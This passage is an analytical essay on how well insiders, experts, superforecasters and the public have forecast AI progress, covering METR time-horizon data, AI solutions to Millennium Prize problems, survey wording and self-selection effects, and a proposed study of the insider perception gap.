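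In spring, the public expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and the experts expected 3 hours and 24 minutes. Claude Mythos passed the public's forecast on May 8, before the survey had closed, with 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is still the latest record on METR's time-horizon page, though METR warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models and names several that it hasn't measured. No model listed there has reached the experts' forecast, but a new measurement would probably exceed it. If time horizons have kept doubling every seven months, as METR originally estimated, the best system at the end of December will manage tasks of between six and seven hours.

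Todd concludes from records like these that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His own forecasts were also mostly too slow, even though he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He chose which forecasts to discuss, so they aren't a neutral sample, but his ranking of experts and the public agrees with the FrontierMath result.

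### The Millennium Prize Problems

The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* report (2025). The report describes the forecasts of superforecasters and the public as largely similar to the experts', so insiders and outsiders hardly differed on this question.

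The experts disagreed among themselves much more. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance and another quarter gave 10% or less. The optimists often cited the recent gold medals at the Olympiad and Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, within a year or a year and a half. The doubters replied that Olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One expert wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all".

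On September 8, 2026, about a year after the panel answered, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems. The problem asks whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a proof by an internal system that it can break down, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hassabis had been nearly right about the date, though the solution came from a rival company.

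On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, solved a second problem with the company's model Claude by proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

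The AI researchers were further off than the panel. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 authors at leading AI conferences, whose median estimate for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, almost 30 years away. It took 21 months. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about 2037, some 17 years before the researchers' date. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gives a median of December 2035, from 17 forecasters, for an AI system that solves a Millennium problem on its own and has the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Most people would expect this to take longer than meeting the researchers' condition, which is less strict.

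This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks that AI researchers are too pessimistic about their own field. Seventeen people is a very small sample. The researchers answered before AI reached gold level at the Olympiad, and the panel answered just after. Unlike the researchers' question, the panel's also counted substantial help from AI.

A forecast of 10% isn't refuted just because the event happens, since about one in ten events forecast at 10% should happen. Some panelists also gave low figures for a reason unrelated to AI. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so a panelist who thought the question depended on the prize could answer close to zero for 2027 while expecting a proof soon.

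Mathematicians and superforecasters were still surprised the second time. Williams reports that after the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Even the people with the earliest access were surprised. OpenAI set its new model to work on all six open problems on September 1, after rumors that someone had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The company still spent millions of dollars running up to 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours, so someone there presumably thought the attempt was worthwhile.

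### Where insiders expected too much

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of insiders being too optimistic. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in a TED talk that his elder son, then 11, would be able to get a driver's license in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Urmson's son reached driving age before any company had opened a fully driverless service to the general public, and Tesla had no robotaxi service in 2020. Driverless cars now carry passengers in several American cities, so the engineers were right that it could be done. But they badly underestimated how long it would take, even though they knew the technology as well as anyone.

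By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled only five forecasts. It counted one as correct, the gold medal at the Olympiad, and four as missed, all of them from insiders. But such a ledger treats a near miss the same as a distant one. Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 failed in the same month that Karpathy stopped typing most of his own code, whereas Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong by many years.

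Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that progress was running at 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario *AI 2027*. At that rate, one year of the scenario takes about a year and a half, and the burst of progress it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

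Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predict for six months from now will happen in six to 18 months. He considers this a small error, and for a six-month forecast it is. But 18 months is three times as long as predicted, and if the same ratio applied to a ten-year forecast, the event could arrive 20 years late. Self-driving cars suggest that forecasts can be off by about that ratio when a product has to work safely on public roads.

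### How the three views fare

Researchers expected too little progress, as they would if frontier work makes them underestimate it. Their estimate of 2054 is the most striking example. But superforecasters and the public, who don't do frontier work, also expected too little, and in 2022 the superforecasters expected even less than the experts. A cause that affects only researchers can't be the main explanation of an error that nearly everyone made. It might still have made the researchers' error larger, which would fit their being further off on the Millennium problems than the panel was.

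Outsiders have consistently underestimated AI's test scores since 2022, which contradicts the view that they overrate progress. Their broader forecasts from a few years earlier fit that view better. In 2018, the average American forecast was an even chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person by 2026. That year is nearly over, and in July the best agent could still match a professional on only about one freelance project in six. The median American put the chance at 54% by 2028, which leaves two years, but AI would have to improve enormously at both physical and desk work to reach that level. Researchers surveyed in the same period gave much later dates, which haven't arrived, so nobody can yet call them accurate.

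Self-driving cars also lend this view some support, since they show that limits that matter in daily use can hold a technology back for years after an impressive demonstration. In that case, though, the people who were too optimistic were insiders. Pure mathematics was different because a computer can check a proof, so a system can fail thousands of times and only the attempt that works needs to be published.

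The records best support the view that those closest to the newest systems see progress most clearly. Experts were less wrong than superforecasters in 2022 and less wrong than the public on FrontierMath, and a group made up largely of AI professionals forecast the 2025 scores quite well. However, OpenAI's staff didn't foresee what their own model would do within days. AI also progressed quickly throughout the period, so habitual optimists would have forecast it well. Company leaders would have predicted rapid progress in any case, to attract investors or because optimists start companies. The experts' climate forecasts show how the same optimism leads to errors when a technology stalls. Separating knowledge of AI from optimism about it would require a period in which AI slowed down, to see whether insiders noticed first.

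### Missed forecasts and perceived pace

A person can know exactly how fast AI has improved and still make a poor forecast. Todd explains that his early predictions were too slow because, although he knew progress had sped up in 2024, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He therefore often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Researchers who agree about the pace of past progress can still make different forecasts, depending on which growth rate they expect in the future. Suppose two researchers agree that the doubling time for time horizons used to be 210 days and has recently been 135. One expects the recent rate to continue and predicts that time horizons will grow about 6.5-fold in the next year. The other thinks the recent rate was a lucky streak and predicts growth of about 3.3-fold. If the first is right, the second's forecast will be too low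 by about half.

Conversely, someone who wrongly believes that AI barely improved last year may still forecast the next year accurately because they expect a surge of investment to speed up progress. The accuracy of a forecast therefore doesn't prove how well the forecaster understood past progress. The researchers who said 2054 may have underrated what AI had already done in mathematics, or they may have judged that correctly and overestimated how much harder a Millennium problem is than anything AI had solved by then.

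## Whether a perception gap can be measured

Most surveys ask people to forecast AI progress instead of asking directly how fast they think AI has improved. A forecast depends on a person's view of past progress, but also on their expectations and how they interpret the question. Surveys also include only people who agreed to take part. If two groups differ in any of these ways, the result can look like a perception gap.

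### Sixty-nine years from a change of wording

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The 1,714 who answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, together forecast a 50% chance of it by 2047. The 774 who answered about machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply forecast a 50% chance by 2116, although machines that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation.

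The same thing had happened in both earlier surveys in the series.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Counted from 2023, the forecast date was 93 years away for occupations and 24 years away for tasks, so the change of wording nearly quadrupled the forecast time. It had a similar effect on the dates for a 10% chance, which were 14 years away for occupations and 4 for tasks.

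Grace and colleagues don't know why people answered differently about tasks and occupations, but they suggest several possible reasons. People were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the survey's instructions were to consider only whether it was feasible.

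Because a change in wording can shift answers by 69 years, it is risky to compare groups that answered different questions. Zhang and Dafoe's 35-year gap between Americans and AI researchers comes from such a comparison, and it is only about half as large as the wording effect.

Walsh's survey allows a safer comparison because everyone read the same definition. If a wording makes both groups' predicted dates 30 years later, the gap between them stays the same, but a wording can also affect one group more than the other. Suppose researchers predict 2047 when asked about tasks and 2116 when asked about occupations, while the public predicts 2040 and 2050. The gap is then 7 years with the first wording and 66 with the second. To test for this effect, a survey would have to give each wording to a random half of each group.

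The format of the question also affects forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They gave the other half fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and asked for probabilities. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. AI authors and news readers in Walsh's survey also differed by roughly a factor of two, so format alone can change researchers' forecasts by about as much as the gap between those two groups.

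Even larger effects are possible with very small probabilities. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when people answered with odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Questions about the pace of AI rarely involve such small probabilities, but they often ask for figures that few people have considered.

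### The disputed question about rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and members of the public what percentage of its panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best matched what had happened. For "rapid progress", the experts' figure was 23% and the public's was 26%. The institute presented these figures as probabilities in November 2025, although participants had estimated shares of the panel.

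Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, using elections as a comparison. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90% rather than 55%, and you can't work out which from the predicted vote share alone.

A forum writer who goes by titotal then showed that the institute's paper had mixed up three questions:

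- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Participants saw the question about percentages, but a footnote described the question about the most common choice. The main text presented the results as the probability of rapid progress.

One person can give different answers to these without changing their mind. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

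0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

or 36%. Now suppose the same person expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The average share they should expect is 35%. Read in the other direction, the calculation is more troubling. A person with that opinion of the panel who answers 23% would privately give rapid progress a chance of only about 5%.

Few people probably did any such arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, including its descriptions of the three scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it, and the paper's authors had confused the versions. Nobody can tell which question each participant answered.

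The institute defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes, so the institute can reward accurate answers. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that the question is useful for a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, because it makes him predict what his colleagues will think. titotal accepted that some questions should have checkable answers, but recommended also asking people directly how likely they think rapid progress is.

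By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The critics and the institute agree that the panel's other findings don't depend on this question. But the correction matters for comparing experts with the public, because the public's extra three points might mean that it expects faster progress, or only that it expects experts to be more easily impressed.

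Karger and colleagues later ran a survey with nearly the same scenarios but asked how likely each was to be a panel's most common choice. The average probability given to rapid progress was 14% among economists, 16% among people from AI companies and policy organizations, and 18% among the public. These figures are all well below those from the original question, but the public's is again slightly higher than the experts'. This fits the idea that a change of wording can shift everyone's answers without changing the gap between groups. The evidence is weak because the participants were different people, who answered months later and had seen the earlier panel's averages.

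Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario was too optimistic, and one of the paper's authors replied that some people thought it had already happened. Bouchard put its chance of happening by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. People who had read the same description disagreed about whether it was already true or nearly impossible within five years. Answers to the question therefore partly reflect what people think AI can do today, and nobody can separate that from their forecasts.

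### Careless and mistaken answers

Murphy and colleagues excluded 35 members of the public (2.5%) and 2 experts (0.5%) for low effort. They knew how accurate some members of the public had been earlier, and this accuracy had no consistent link with how much progress those people expected.

The less accurate forecasters expected more progress on several questions, giving higher figures for driverless taxi rides, AI-discovered drugs, AI's electricity use and the chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem. The more accurate forecasters gave higher figures for investment in AI and the use of AI companions. The correlations between past accuracy and forecasts were all weak, ranging from −0.2 to 0.27. Even for the question with the strongest correlation, past accuracy accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how the forecasts ranked.

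Careless answers therefore don't seem to explain why the public expected fewer driverless taxi rides than the experts did. If anything, removing the least accurate forecasters would widen that gap. But this check is limited, because even the least accurate forecasters were probably more careful than a typical poll respondent. Most of the group had taken part in demanding studies that lasted several weeks.

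A careful person can also misunderstand a question. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI tutoring in schools because participants had read it in opposite ways. A milder misunderstanding could go unnoticed, especially if it affected one group more than the other. For example, a machine learning researcher knows what a score of 50% on a benchmark means, whereas someone new to the subject may think of a failing grade at school.

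### Who agrees to answer

Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, and 15% of those they reached took part. If the other 85% would have predicted high-level machine intelligence ten years later than the participants did, on average, then the average for all the researchers reached would be 8.5 years later than the survey's. Recruiting more volunteers similar to the participants would not correct this error.

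The team looked for such a bias by comparing 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers. Researchers in industry responded at 61% of the average rate, those with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and those in Asia at 84%. The lower rate in Asia matters because researchers who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but its effect on the average is small. If 40% of the researchers invited were in Asia, they would make up about 34% of respondents, and correcting for this would move the average date by less than a year.

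Other evidence also suggests that enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, participants received $50, and just 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

The shortage of company researchers is harder to dismiss, because they are the people most likely to have used unreleased systems. The Forecasting Research Institute had the same difficulty. Of the 1,640 industry professionals it listed as possible panelists, 57 (3.5%) had completed at least one survey by the third round, compared with 11% of policy specialists. Weighting the answers, as Murphy and colleagues did, works only if the engineers who answered think like those who didn't. If people working on the fastest-moving projects are too busy for a 44-minute survey, or aren't allowed to discuss their work,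 the panel will miss the insiders who see the most rapid progress.

Self-selection affects outsiders too, including Walsh's news readers. Weighting can match a sample to the country's population by age and education, but there is no official count of how many people are fascinated by AI or tired of hearing about it.

### Predicting what other people think

Researchers who complain about hype are claiming to know what other people believe, and they may be wrong. The AAAI's survey recorded what researchers thought of other people's opinions but didn't measure those opinions. In the 2023 survey, 55% of the AI authors who answered a similar question said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding the research.

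In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues compared people's predictions of others' opinions with what those others actually thought. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive or feel things from its own point of view. They also asked participants to predict the median answers. Both groups tended to predict earlier dates than the real medians, although each predicted its own group's dates accurately when given probabilities and asked for years.

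The two groups' own forecasts were similar. Both gave 2050 as the median year for a 50% chance, and Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference in timing overall. Comparing single figures could still suggest a gap in either direction. The median researcher gave a 70% chance by 2100 and the median member of the public gave 60%, so researchers seem to expect it sooner. But for a 90% chance, the public's median year was 2075 and the researchers' was 2100.

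None of this measures how fast people think AI is progressing, because subjective experience isn't the same as ability. But the method could easily be adapted to do so. Suppose researchers think a certain kind of AI system gained 30 points on a test last year, and the public thinks it gained 25. If researchers predict that the public will say 50, they believe the public exaggerates progress, when it actually sees slightly less progress than researchers do. A survey like this could show whether a researcher who calls progress slow disagrees with the public's actual view or with a view the researcher wrongly attributes to it. Someone would still have to know the real gain to tell which group is right.

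### Feeling faster and being faster

METR has compared people's impressions of AI with measurements, though on a different question. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed.

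If a task would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI, it took them 119 minutes with AI, but they thought it had taken 80. Estimates from people with no experience of these particular tasks were further off. Economists whom METR asked to predict the result expected AI to save 39% of the time, and machine learning experts expected 38%.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. This time, programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time. METR thinks they probably understate the savings, because some programmers refused to join if they had to do part of their work without AI, and many who joined held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

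The first trial shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool they have just used helped them. However, the programmers in the trial overrated AI, whereas frontier researchers supposedly underrate it. The programmers were also using AI tools rather than building them, and METR measured their productivity rather than the field's progress.

A person can also misjudge how much a tool helps and still judge its improvement correctly. The returning programmers took 19% more time with AI in the first trial and 18% less in the second. If they had overrated AI by 39 percentage points both times, they would have thought it saved them 20% of their time in the first trial and 57% in the second. The difference between those estimates is 37 points, which matches the actual improvement.

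### A test of the frontier effect

A study of whether working at the frontier makes progress look slow would need people's estimates of past progress and a correct answer to compare them with. Karger and colleagues came close with a short quiz on the current state of AI. One question asked for AI's longest time horizon at a 50% success rate, with choices from a few minutes to a few weeks. If the quiz also asked about an earlier date, the difference between a person's two answers would show how much they think AI has improved.

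A study could use benchmarks from several subfields, such as language, vision and robotics. The organizers would run models from two dates, perhaps two years apart, on them and keep the scores secret. Insiders and outsiders would read a description of each benchmark, see some sample problems and estimate how many points the best model had gained. Each insider would do this for their own subfield and for others.

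Suppose the true gain is 40 points on every benchmark. Insiders estimate 25 for their own subfield and 38 for the others. The effect of closeness is the difference between their errors:

(25 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −15 − (−2) = −13

Closeness to the work has lowered the insiders' estimates for their own subfields by 13 points. If outsiders estimate 45 points for every benchmark, the insiders' estimates are 20 points lower than the outsiders' in the insiders' own subfields and 7 points lower in the others. Closeness would then explain 13 points of the 20-point perception gap, and the other 7 would come from something else that distinguishes insiders from outsiders, such as a general dislike of hype.

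The errors matter as much as the difference between them. All the insiders in this table are invented, and the true gain is always 40.

| Type of insider | Estimate for own subfield | Estimate for other subfields | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by closeness | 25 | 38 | −13 |
| Pessimistic about all of AI | 25 | 26 | −1 |
| Informed by closeness | 39 | 52 | −13 |

The effect is −13 whether closeness to their subfield misleads insiders or informs them. But informed insiders are nearly right about their own subfield and overrate progress in others, as one would expect if outsiders exaggerate progress and researchers see the limits. Surveys limited to people's own subfields can't distinguish any of these cases, because they include neither a correct answer nor an estimate for another subfield.

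This design also avoids the problem with comparing veterans and newcomers, since everyone estimates progress over the same two years. It wouldn't need a huge sample either. If the difference between a person's two errors has a standard deviation of 25 points across insiders, a sample of 100 would give a standard error of 2.5 points, small enough to detect a 13-point effect easily.

Keeping the scores secret would be harder, because researchers follow the well-known benchmarks in their subfield and would remember the results. The organizers would need new tests without published scores. They would also have to match the benchmarks' starting scores, because a rise from 2% to 42% may not look like the same amount of progress as one from 50% to 90%. To guard against other differences between benchmarks, they could ask language researchers and robotics researchers to estimate progress in both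 fields, so that each test came from one group's field but not the other's.

No published study appears to have measured this gap, but existing surveys offer a few hints of what one might find. In the 2016 survey, researchers with more experience reported slower progress in their own subfields, whereas Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that time in the field had no significant effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). That difference would make sense if closeness affects how people see their own work but not how they see AI as a whole, although the two surveys asked very different questions. When the 2023 respondents named occupations they thought machines would take over last, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own. They may have seen difficulties there that they overlooked in other people's jobs, or they may have been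 right about which work is hardest to automate.

Even a well-run test would cover only progress that a benchmark can measure. A researcher might correctly estimate a gain of 40 points and still call progress slow, because the benchmark leaves out the problem they care about.
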